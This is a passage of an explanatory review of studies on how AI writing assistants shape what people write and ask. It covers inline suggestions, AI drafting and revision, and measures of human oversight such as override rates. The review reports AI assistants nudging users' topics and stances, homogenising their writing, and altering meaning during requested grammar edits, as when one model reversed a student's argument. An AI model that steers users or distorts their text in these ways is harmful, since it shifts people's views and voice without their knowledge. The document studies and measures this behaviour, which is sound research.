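Here $p_1$ is the share of people who write about a topic after seeing a suggestion on it during the session, and $p_0$ is the share among those who never see one. As an invented example, suppose 20% of people write about loneliness without seeing a suggestion on it. Their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.97 raises the odds to about 0.99, or a share of about 50%. The share is then 2.5 times as high, although the odds are almost four times as high. With an odds ratio of 1.65, the share would rise from 20% to 29%.

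The smaller ratio is more informative because it counts only the text people typed themselves. Anyone who accepts a suggested sentence about loneliness has an essay that mentions loneliness, so the 3.97 partly reflects the accepted suggestions themselves. If people also type more about suggested topics, the suggestions may have affected what they went on to think about.

Even so, the 1.65 figure doesn't isolate the influence of suggestions that people ignored. It includes people who accepted the first half of a sentence about loneliness and typed the rest, and people who accepted a whole sentence and then added an example. Both cases fit the idea of reactive writing. To test whether just reading a suggestion is enough to influence what someone writes about, the researchers would need to look only at topics on which a person had accepted no suggestions, and they don't report that comparison.

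### Arguing against a suggestion

Some people took up a topic because they disagreed with the assistant's suggestions. One interviewee, whose view of social media was less favorable than the positive suggestions, wanted to argue against them and replaced the suggested text with something much more negative. Another wanted to "push back" at a suggestion and wrote about the same topic from the other side.

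Suppose someone with anaemia is writing about going vegan, and the assistant suggests "it's better for the planet". They reject the suggestion and write that one person's dinner makes no difference to the climate. The log records the rejection, and a study that measured only opinions would count this as resistance to the assistant. But the person is now writing about the climate, which they might not have mentioned otherwise, and they may never get to their anaemia.

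Answering an opposing argument can also improve an essay, so this kind of influence isn't necessarily bad for the writer. The log analysis grouped text by topic without separating agreement from disagreement, so it can't show how often people answered opposing arguments.

### When the suggestion follows the writer

A more serious problem with the odds ratios is that the assistant bases each suggestion on what the person has already typed. Someone who begins with "Teenagers can't put their phones down" will probably get a suggestion about addiction, but they had already raised the topic. The analysis compares all the suggestions in a session with the whole essay, including text written before a suggestion appeared, so this person contributes to the odds ratio of 1.65 even if the suggestion changed nothing.

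The assistant in these sessions tended to follow its users. Jakesch and colleagues found that it kept to its assigned side less often when it was finishing a sentence the writer had started.

The word counts have a similar weakness. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 1.95 more words that the person typed themselves on that topic. But the analysis doesn't adjust for essay length, and people who write longer essays pause more often, see more suggestions and write more about most topics.

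The logs are timestamped, so researchers could count only what people typed after the first suggestion on a topic. This would only partly separate the influence of the suggestions from what people already planned to write, because a good language model can often predict a sentence's topic before it appears.

The difference between the two assistants' users is much stronger evidence. The 2023 experiment assigned the assistants at random, so the two groups were similar on average. Yet people with the positive assistant gave more of their text to global connectivity and keeping up with friends and family, while people with the critical one gave more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. The writers' own habits can't easily explain that. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal", which is fair for the odds ratios but too cautious for this comparison.

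Comparing either assistant with no assistant is a little less reliable than comparing the two assistants with each other. Data cleaning removed about 17% of sessions in each assistant group but only 9% in the control group, so the people who remained in the control group may differ slightly from those in the assistant groups.

The comparison has two other limits. The researchers don't report a separate test of the difference between the two groups for text that people typed themselves. The assistants' suggestions also favored one side, and arguments for a side tend to involve particular topics. For example, someone who has just come to think that social media is harmful will naturally write about addiction. The suggested topics could have changed people's opinions, or the change in opinion could have changed their topics.

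### An assistant that favours topics

An earlier experiment avoided the second limit by varying the topics of the assistant's suggestions rather than the side they supported. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (2023), Poddar, Sinha and colleagues asked 200 people to introduce themselves as hosts on a website for travellers. They trained three versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles. One version mostly suggested text about hobbies and interests, one about work and education, and one about hospitality. They assigned the versions at random and counted the words each person wrote on each topic.

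| Average words about | Interests assistant | Work assistant | Hospitality assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote roughly twice as much about their interests or their work when the assistant favoured that topic. The effect on hospitality was weaker. Poddar and colleagues point out that people introducing themselves as hosts would write a lot about hospitality anyway, which left less room for an increase.

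These counts include accepted text, so the researchers also ran a regression that let the assistant's effect vary with the number of words each person accepted. They estimated that someone who accepted none would still write about 9.9 more words on their interests with the interests assistant than with the work assistant.

This is better evidence than the 1.65 on whether suggestions influence what people type themselves, because the writer's own text didn't determine which assistant they got. However, people decide for themselves how much to accept, so those who accept little may differ from the rest in other ways. The two researchers who labelled the topics knew which assistant each person had used, and the final sample had only 192 people. The experiment also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show how much each assistant changed what people would have written alone.

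Together with the comparison between the positive and critical assistants, it is good evidence that inline suggestions change what people write about. It is less certain how much they change the text people type themselves, and 1.65 is probably an overestimate.

### Other places and times for suggestions

Bhat and colleagues suggest keeping inline suggestions for when the writer's direction is clear, so that they help finish a thought instead of replacing it. They would show suggestions that could change the topic or stance less often and away from the cursor, for example in a sidebar. Assistants could also offer several options and show how each would change the text. The researchers didn't test these proposals, though other studies have tested parts of them.

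Arnold and colleagues ran one of those tests in their caption experiment, before the proposals were made. A third version of their keyboard showed suggestions only when its confidence in them passed a threshold, which the researchers set so that suggestions would appear about half the time. Captions still contained 0.9 fewer unpredictable words than captions written without suggestions, compared with 1.1 fewer when suggestions were always on, so showing fewer suggestions did not clearly reduce the effect. But the keyboard's confidence depended on which word usually comes next, so it could still show suggestions to a writer who hadn't decided what to say.

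Delaying suggestions until people have ideas of their own looks more promising. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to come up with arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. A random half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others first had to write at least three ideas without it. The second group's ideas were less similar to the model's, and they felt more ownership of their ideas. The lower similarity is partly due to the design, since the second group had to include ideas they wrote before seeing any of the model's. But keeping those early ideas is also the practical appeal of a delay, because a would-be vegan who has already written down "my partner cooks" is less likely to forget it when the assistant mentions the planet. The participants used GPT-4 in a separate panel, so the experiment doesn't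 show when inline suggestions should appear.

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) built something close to the proposed sidebar. When the writer pauses, a small tag can appear beside the text, and it fades after 15 seconds if ignored. Clicking the tag opens a suggestion phrased as a question. Sixteen people at a large software company used the system for a week. They often ignored the tags to keep writing, and found this kind of help less intrusive.

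The study had no comparison group with inline suggestions and didn't measure topics. Questions in a sidebar can also supply topics. In one of the researchers' examples, someone writing about how elite athletes train gets a question about using Rafael Nadal's drills or Roger Federer's recovery routines. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the same suggestions either at the cursor or in a sidebar, then compare the topics in what they typed themselves.

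The closest evidence that presentation matters comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in which a static list of arguments shifted opinions less than live suggestions did. However, the list differed from the suggestions in both where and when it appeared.

Letting people ask for suggestions is another way to avoid interruptions. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people who requested suggestions still felt less ownership of the text than when they wrote without them, although the two conditions involved different kinds of writing. How much ownership people feel also doesn't reliably show where a topic came from, as the interviewees who felt in full control illustrate.

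Offering several options helps only if they differ. Arnold and colleagues' restaurant-review keyboard always showed three phrases, and its bias still carried over into the reviews. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a prototype in which the writer builds the assistant's reply a few words at a time. In its example, a writer describing a book is offered "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", and picks "presents" to avoid exaggerating. The writer can see the choice of wording, but all three options continue the same sentence about the same book.

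*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) tried a cue that shows people how much they are borrowing from AI. Participants pasted any AI text they had consulted into an editor, and a sidebar showed how closely their draft matched it as they wrote. They thought aloud while using it, which can reveal how they understand the display but not how it affects their topics. If such a display relies on shared wording, it could miss someone who reads AI text about the planet and then writes about last summer's heat in their own words.

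## What AI drafting and revision do to a text's meaning and variety

A chatbot can write a whole message or revise someone's draft. Unlike the assistants in the opinion experiments, the ones in this section weren't told to favour one side of an issue. They still sometimes changed what a text argued, and they made different people's texts more alike. These changes tended to be larger when people had the AI do more of the writing.

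### Neutral essays and the people who chose them

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Another model then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or staying neutral.

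Of the 55 people with a chatbot, 28 took little or no text from it, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. That figure is a relative increase, although the wording of the paper's introduction suggests that 70% of essays switched to neutral. For example, if 40% of the essays written without AI were neutral (an invented figure), about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be neutral.

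People decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, so light and heavy users could have differed from the start, and random assignment doesn't rule this out. For example, someone with no strong view about money may be more likely both to let a chatbot write the essay and to end up neutral. The researchers sorted people into light and heavy users before analysing the essays, which kept them from choosing a dividing line that suited the results but didn't solve this problem.

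A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who didn't, but the experiment is small for that comparison. If we use the invented 40% and assume light users were no more neutral than people without AI, about 53% of the 55 would be neutral. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the neutral essays failed to convey people's actual opinions, but this is also unclear, because the questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits, not about money and happiness. Heavy users did say their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone.

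In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) avoided self-selection by giving everyone an AI version. In their main study, 1,501 adults in the UK each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's input, which the person could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions than in their own.

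So AI drafting doesn't always make writing more neutral. One likely reason the results differ is that the models in the UK study always received the person's opinion, while someone writing about money could ask for an essay without giving one. A model may set out both sides if it isn't given an opinion, but state an opinion it is given more firmly than the person would. The topics and measures also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

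### When people ask only for grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested revision, using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after receiving expert feedback. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts, with and without the feedback, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

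This comparison has no self-selection, because the students and the models revised the same essays. The researchers converted each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far it had moved from the first draft. The students' revisions moved slightly, in different directions. The models' revisions mostly moved further, in a shared direction. After reading examples, the researchers describe this direction as towards support for self-driving cars.

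The best-known claim from this test is that the models changed the meaning even when asked only to fix grammar. In one example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the first point to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason and no longer supports the conclusion.

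The average changes are less alarming. When the models received only the request for grammar edits, the essays shifted by 0.010 to 0.013 on the researchers' main scale. For Gemini and GPT-5 mini, the shift roughly tripled, to 0.033 and 0.042, when the request came with the expert's feedback. But that feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models had conflicting instructions. The same conflict may arise when someone pastes in a teacher's comments and asks for a grammar check. Asking for a grammar check alone is much less risky, though it can still produce a reversal like the one above.

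The paper's "minimal edits" also allowed more change than the name suggests. The models were told to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so large changes are unsurprising. On a second scale, these revisions moved the essays by 0.23 to 0.35, while grammar edits by two of the models moved them by 0.04 and 0.05.

### Less variety in style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and reported that AI rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50% while keeping the core content. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

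The complexity score averages five measures, such as how often a text repeats words and how far apart related words are in a sentence. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so low variance means the texts are similar in complexity. When variance falls by 21–50%, the typical distance from the mean falls by about 11–29%.

The 21–50% figure comes from a controlled test on only 2,000 of the texts: 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research paper abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrote each one. The two main instructions were to rephrase the text or to improve its grammar, which gave 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. Variance fell significantly in 10 of them. In one it fell, but not significantly, and in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, it rose by 23%.

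Most of the 880,000 texts belong to a separate analysis of Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined over time in all three. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence of cause. The abstracts were already becoming more alike before the release. In news, the share of AI-written articles didn't predict later changes in variance. The share of AI-written stories on Reddit did, but that test used 20 months of past data when ChatGPT had been available for only two years.

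### Did the meaning change or not?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether revision preserves meaning, but they tested different things.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Sourati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Student essays arguing about self-driving cars | Mainly Facebook posts and personal essays, plus stories, abstracts, news and speeches |
| Instructions | Revise, rewrite, correct, finish or expand, with or without expert feedback | Rephrase, correct or polish, sometimes with an instruction to keep the meaning |
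| Models | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku | GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 |
| Test of meaning | Shift from the draft, compared with the student's own revision | Similarity between the original and the rewrite |

Sourati and colleagues scored similarity from the angle between two lists of numbers, $a$ for the original and $b$ for the rewrite:

$$\operatorname{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

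A score of 1 means that the lists of numbers representing the two texts point in the same direction. In the study, 87% of scores were above 0.95. That doesn't mean 95% of the meaning survived, because the scale depends on the model that produces the numbers. Swapping "drawbacks" and "benefits" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but the score could still be very high because the subject and most of the words stay the same. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of texts by hand and found only minor differences. However, all 20 came from the Reddit stories, which can keep their events through a rewrite and have no conclusion to reverse.

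The study's data suggest that rewriting changed more than surface polish. Software that guesses an author's party from a speech in Congress labelled Republicans as Democrats more often after the speeches were rewritten. This shows that a text can keep a high similarity score and still lose some of the signals that readers use to place its author. The software relies on word patterns, so the result isn't evidence that any speech changed its position.

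In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) found a similar split between topic and tone. They had four small open models polish messages and used other models to analyze the results. Llama 3.1 changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the prediction but removes the contempt. Across the test messages, Llama preserved 98% of the signal about a message's topic but only 42% of the signal about its hostility. Qwen3-14B, which changed far fewer words, preserved 94% of the hostility signal. Human readers might pick up cues that the models used for analysis missed.

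Röttger and colleagues provide the best evidence that it matters how much of the writing people hand over to a model, because they randomly assigned what the model received. When it received only a number showing how much the person agreed with the proposal, readers' ratings of the writer changed by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales. When it received the person's bullet points, the ratings changed by 10.2 points. When it received a full paragraph, they changed by 6.0 points if the model was asked to improve it and 4.8 if it was asked to rewrite it. Revision therefore changed readers' ratings about half as much as drafting did.

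Both studies can be right about most of what they measured. Polishing a finished text usually keeps its subject and main events, but it can change the tone and sometimes a crucial claim. Models change an argument more when they have to supply parts of it or respond to criticism of it. The evidence doesn't show that every AI edit changes what the writer meant, but an edited text can score high on similarity to the original even when something important has changed.

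### Suggestions that favour Western examples

Inline suggestions can make texts more alike, as whole drafts can. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied suggestions of up to ten words. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then an email asking their boss for leave. They randomly assigned people to write with suggestions from GPT-4o or without any.

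The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for the festival, although the researchers hadn't told it to prefer Western examples. Indian participants took about half of their text from the suggestions, and Americans about 42%.

With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Essays also became more alike within each country. To measure how far each group moved towards the other, the researchers compared essays written with AI in one country to essays written without it in the other. The Indians' essays moved towards the Americans' usual style by 0.22 standard deviations, while the Americans' moved towards the Indians' by 0.12.

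The researchers also trained software to guess which country each writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "India" would have been right 55% of the time, because 55% of the people with suggestions were Indian. People weren't asked to write about food or festivals in the emails, so the suggestions seem to have affected more than their choice of examples. Better grammar doesn't easily explain the drop in accuracy either, because errors in the Indian participants' essays didn't fall significantly.

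The change is clearer in people's descriptions than in their choices. One person writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and cows. An essay written with AI mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any holiday. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians without AI suggestions and 5 of the 36 with them, which is almost the same share. Three people chose sushi, all of them with suggestions.

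These results are good evidence that the suggestions made essays more alike, but weaker evidence that the shift was mainly towards the West. The difference between 0.22 and 0.12 is small. The similarity tests also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the same 118 people wrote them all, so the results look more certain than they are. Adding a group that used a model trained mostly on Indian writing would help show whether the Western examples caused the shift.

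### How small changes add up

In the study by Röttger and colleagues, people could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to the paragraph they had written themselves in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI paragraph.

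What no single writer can see is that everyone else's text is moving too. Readers' impressions of the writers became more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Suppose an assistant moves each text a fraction $k$ of the way from the writer's own position $x_i$ to a common point $m$. The new position $y_i$ and the new variance are then

$$y_i=(1-k)\,x_i+k\,m,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(y)=(1-k)^2\operatorname{Var}(x)$$

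The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 points to 20.5, as it would if each text moved about 15% of the way toward the common point ($k \approx 0.15$). A writer who starts 10 points away would move only 1.5 points and could easily approve the result, but the variance across all writers falls by 28%. If positions are normally distributed around the common point, the share of texts more than two original standard deviations from it drops from 4.6% to 1.9%, so more than half of the most unusual texts would no longer stand out, even though most texts barely changed.

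An assistant reduces variety only if it pulls people towards a common point. If it made everyone 5 points more confident, the average would rise but the variety would stay the same. Changes in different directions, like those the students made when revising their own essays, could add variety. Using models from several AI companies may not help much, because they tend to push in the same direction. Röttger and colleagues found no case where two of their three models produced significant distortions in opposite directions.

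Public debate also depends on whether anyone raises uncommon considerations. Suppose a council asks for letters about vegan school meals, and 5% of parents, writing alone, would mention a child's anaemia. The chance that at least one of 20 letters mentions it is 64%. If AI drafting removed half of these mentions, the chance would fall to 40%, and the council would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. These figures are invented, but the loss of personal detail is plausible. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models for a general revision of the student essays, pronouns fell by 40–60%, and the researchers describe a move away from first-person argument.

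*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which access to AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

Abdulhai and colleagues looked for such an effect in peer reviews at an AI conference, where detection software classed 21% of reviews as AI-generated. They compared about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written review and one AI-written review. The human reviews were 58% more likely to list a lack of clarity as a weakness, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility. The AI reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, though this gap is much smaller than the "full point" reported in the paper's abstract. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from differences between the reviewers themselves. Still, if many reviewers' AI assistants stress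 reproducibility, authors will have a reason to work on it, even if each review is reasonable.

None of these studies directly measured the range of views in a public debate. People can write in similar styles and still disagree, and an assistant may help people who would otherwise have written nothing to take part. The case that assistants narrow the range of views is strongest where they change which reasons people give, and weaker where the only evidence is more uniform vocabulary.

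Companies could reduce some of these distortions, but users may like the result less. Röttger and colleagues first told the model to preserve the writer's stance, but this didn't significantly reduce how extreme writers seemed. They then had it write several versions and automatically chose the one that readers would probably find closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity by 55%. It also made writers seem less confident and clear than the usual AI version did, and the share of writers who preferred the AI text to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

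## Measuring influence on the question as well as on the answer

A common way to judge whether people control an AI system is to count how often they reject or correct its output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejections, and the time reviewers spend, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. These checks begin only after the system has produced an output, when it may already have influenced what the person asked for.

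### What the usual measures take for granted

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs that people reject or change, divided by outputs they see |
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions that people take up, divided by suggestions they see |
| Switch fraction | Cases where people change their answer to match the AI's, divided by cases where they first disagreed with it |
| Weight of advice | How far people move towards the AI's answer, divided by how far from it they started |

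Weight of advice applies to numerical answers:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

Suppose our would-be vegan guesses that vegan food would cost $60 a week, a chatbot's estimate is $100, and they settle on $75. They moved $15 of a possible $40, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.375. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports similar average weights for people revising forecasts: 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A second calculation, which counted rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast, ranked the company's AI first, so the ranking of advisers can depend on the method even when the question is fixed.

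The formula works only if both estimates are answers to the same question. If the chatbot has led the person to ask instead how much they would save by giving up cheese, there is no distance between the estimates to measure. The override rate has the same problem, because someone can reject an answer without going back to their original question.

Researchers who study reliance on AI mostly avoid this problem by choosing the question themselves. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and in 20 of them people answered before seeing the advice. This design is a good way to find out how advice changes an answer. It lets researchers treat reliance as accepting or rejecting the AI's output,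 as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes.

The better measures also take into account whether the advice was correct. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Neither measures the AI's influence on the question, so a person could score 100% on both even if the AI chose every question they answered.

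Suppose someone starts with "Should I become vegan?", accepts a chatbot's offer of a week of vegan dinners, and rejects four of the seven. Their question has changed from whether to become vegan to which vegan dinners to eat. Their override rate of 57% looks like healthy independence because it doesn't capture that change.

Ji (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, arguing that much of the work on AI assistance and oversight assumes that someone has already settled what the decision is about. For example, research on *recourse*, which examines what a rejected applicant would have to change to get a different result, usually starts after the goal is fixed. People can use it to learn how to qualify for a loan, but not whether a loan was what they needed. Ji's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements,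 and Ji acknowledges that some researchers do study how institutions define a problem, such as by turning "need" into a predicted cost.

### Acceptance errs in both directions

An acceptance rate counts completions that people would have typed anyway, and leaves out suggestions that people rejected but that still set the topic. In an invented example, 100 people see the completion "why veganism is bad", and we somehow know what each would have asked without it.

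| | Same question as without it | Different question |
|---|---|---|
| Took the suggestion | 30 | 10 |
| Didn't take it | 45 | 15 |

The acceptance rate is 40%, but only 25 people asked a different question, and 15 of them didn't accept the suggestion. Those 15 might have seen the word "bad" and typed "is a vegan diet dangerous" instead.

If 40 of 100 people accept a suggested query, the suggestion could have influenced almost any share of the 100. It changed nobody's question if those 40 were already about to type it and the other 60 ignored it. It changed everyone's if the 40 had meant to ask something else and the other 60 all reworded their own questions in response to it.

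Real data can contain both errors. People follow about 43% of ChatGPT's proposals, but that figure includes cases where they were about to ask for the same thing. The odds ratio of 1.65 for topics in people's own typing is probably too high, but it suggests influence that a count of accepted suggestions would miss. Adding up the two errors doesn't help, because nobody knows how large either one is.

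### Comparing the questions of two groups

A more direct approach is to compare what people ask with and without suggestions. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 people who are curious about veganism into two groups of 100. In the group without suggestions, 50 people ask "Should I become vegan?" and 50 ask "How do I become vegan?" In the group with suggestions, 20 ask the first question and 80 ask the second.

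Let $P_0(q)$ be the share of people who ask question $q$ without suggestions and $P_1(q)$ the share who ask it with them. The shift is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q\big|P_1(q)-P_0(q)\big|=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8-0.5|+|0.2-0.5|\big)=0.3$$

Statisticians call this the *total variation distance*. It is 0 if the two groups ask the same questions equally often and 1 if they have no questions in common. The sum is halved because each person who changes questions counts twice, once under the old question and once under the new one.

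If the two groups would have behaved alike without suggestions, a shift of 0.3 means that the suggestions changed the question for at least 30% of people. Suppose $x$ people in 100 switched from "whether" to "how" and $y$ switched the other way. The number asking "how" rose from 50 to 80, so $x-y=30$. The total who switched is $x+y=30+2y$, which is at least 30. It could be as high as 70, if all 50 who would have asked "whether" switched to "how" and 20 switched the other way.

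The share of people who ask a different question doesn't depend on what they do with the answers. At least 30% of the second group asked a different question, whether they go on to reject nine out of ten recipes (an override rate of 90%) or accept every one (an override rate of 0%).

The measure can miss a lot of influence. If people were evenly split between two questions and suggestions made everyone switch to the other one, the split would stay even and $D$ would be zero. Random variation also makes $D$ imprecise in small samples. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.3 runs from about 0.17 to 0.43.

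Researchers also have to decide which queries count as the same question. If they treat every wording as a separate question, $D$ will be close to 1 and mostly reflect phrasing, but if they put everything about veganism in one category, $D$ will be zero. It would help to use the earlier test of whether a complete answer to one query would also answer the other. The people sorting the queries shouldn't know which group each query came from.

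Another difficulty is that $D$ can be large by chance when there are many categories. If suggestions have no effect and people choose evenly among 50 questions, $D$ would still be about 0.38 with 100 people per group, because every small random difference adds to the sum. Researchers can check for this by repeatedly shuffling people between the two groups at random and recalculating $D$. If the original value is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, they haven't found an effect.

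### Why the comparison group has to be random

When a person sees suggestions, nobody can observe what they would have asked at that moment without them. A comparison group that saw no suggestions can substitute for that missing observation, but only if it resembles the group that did.

People who switch suggestions off are a poor comparison group, since they may already know what they want to ask. Comparing the months before and after a new feature isn't much better, because a documentary about farming could change what people ask about veganism in the month the feature launches.

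ChatGPT made no suggestion in 57.1% of turns in the conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected, but comparing those turns with the rest would not isolate the effect of suggestions, because they were not made at random. ChatGPT may offer a meal plan mainly to people who already sound keen on cooking, and they would ask different questions from everyone else even without the offer. With random assignment, any such difference between the groups is due to chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

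Companies already run experiments of this kind. The food delivery app that showed AI-generated suggestions to half of its customers could calculate $D$ from its records by sorting searches into types of meal. A search engine could do the same by hiding its suggestions from a small random share of users.

Such a test could also help estimate how often an accepted suggestion changes the question, the unknown quantity in the earlier formula for the effect of autocomplete. Suppose people use suggestions in 23% of searches, and ignored suggestions change nothing. A $D$ of 0.046 would then mean that at least one in five accepted suggestions had changed the question. To have a good chance of detecting a shift that small between two equally common questions, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group, which is very few for a search engine.

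A remaining weakness is that people in the group without suggestions have probably used autocomplete for years and may have learned some of their questions from it. A week-long test measures only what current suggestions add to that earlier influence. Keeping suggestions off for longer would show whether people's questions gradually become less like the ones the software used to offer.

### Recording the question first

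The group comparison gives a minimum for the whole group but can't identify who changed. To find out who did, researchers could ask people to write down their question before any help appears and compare it with what they end up asking. The written question would serve the same purpose as the first answer in a reliance study, but one step earlier. This method could also distinguish people whose questions changed in opposite directions, which $D$ cannot do.

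However, writing down a question may affect it. If Taylor is right that people often start with only a vague area of doubt, asking them to write a question forces them to settle on one, and they may then stick to it. Someone who has written "Should I become vegan?" might resist a suggestion they would otherwise have followed. People also change their questions without any software, as Taylor's student did with the amplifier.

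Randomly assigning people to four groups would deal with both problems. Half of the people would write down their question first. Half of those who wrote and half of those who didn't would then see suggestions. If the suggestions had a smaller effect on those who wrote first, writing the question down would offer some protection, and a search engine could add that step as a feature.

Amani and colleagues traced where the words in a query came from, which is easier because it needs no experiment. This method can identify words the system added, but not ideas the person picked up from an earlier suggestion and then typed themselves. It also needs to count the words the system removed.

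### How much information did the person add?

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a measure based on how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives a text $y$ the probability $p(y)$, the text contains $I(y)=-\log_2 p(y)$ bits of information. The less likely the text, the more bits it has. A prompt $x$ normally makes the resulting text less surprising, and the human contribution is the share of the surprise that the prompt removes:

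$$\phi=\frac{I(y)-I(y\mid x)}{I(y)}$$

If a meal plan contains 100 bits on its own and 40 once the model has seen the prompt, the human contribution is 60%.

The researchers tested this score for human input on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They gave models a full text to polish, a summary, a title or just a subject area, and the score fell as the input became less detailed. People also judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs had more human input. Their judgments matched the score about 96% of the time, although the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores, which would have been harder to judge. In real conversations, one request to edit a text scored 93% and one creative-writing request scored 16%.

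The measure seems good at distinguishing someone who supplies a draft from someone who supplies only a title. But it treats the whole prompt as human-written. If the would-be vegan clicks on the suggestion "Write a week of vegan meals for someone who has been anaemic", they get the same score as someone who thought of the request and typed it.

The same mathematics could be applied to the prompt itself. Choosing among three equally likely suggestions takes about 1.6 bits of information. If the clicked sentence would contain 60 bits without the suggestions (an invented figure), the person supplied less than 3% of its information. This measure would catch influence on the question that the original score misses. But someone who had been about to type that exact sentence would get the same score, so it would show how much of the question the software could have supplied, not how much the software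 changed it.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) defines a related idea, *empowerment*, as the information that an agent's actions carry about what happens next. If a chatbot turns every message into a plan for vegan dinners, the person's choice of message makes little difference, so their empowerment is low. The low score reflects a real loss of control. But a person choosing among three very different meal plans could still score high, because each choice leads to a different outcome, even though none of the plans helps them decide whether to become vegan.

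### An older dispute about power

Political scientists had a similar argument about measurement in the 1960s. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied who held power in New Haven, Connecticut, by recording whose proposals succeeded and whose failed in decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He concluded that different people had influence over different issues and that no single elite ran the city. An override rate similarly counts who gets their way once there is something to decide.

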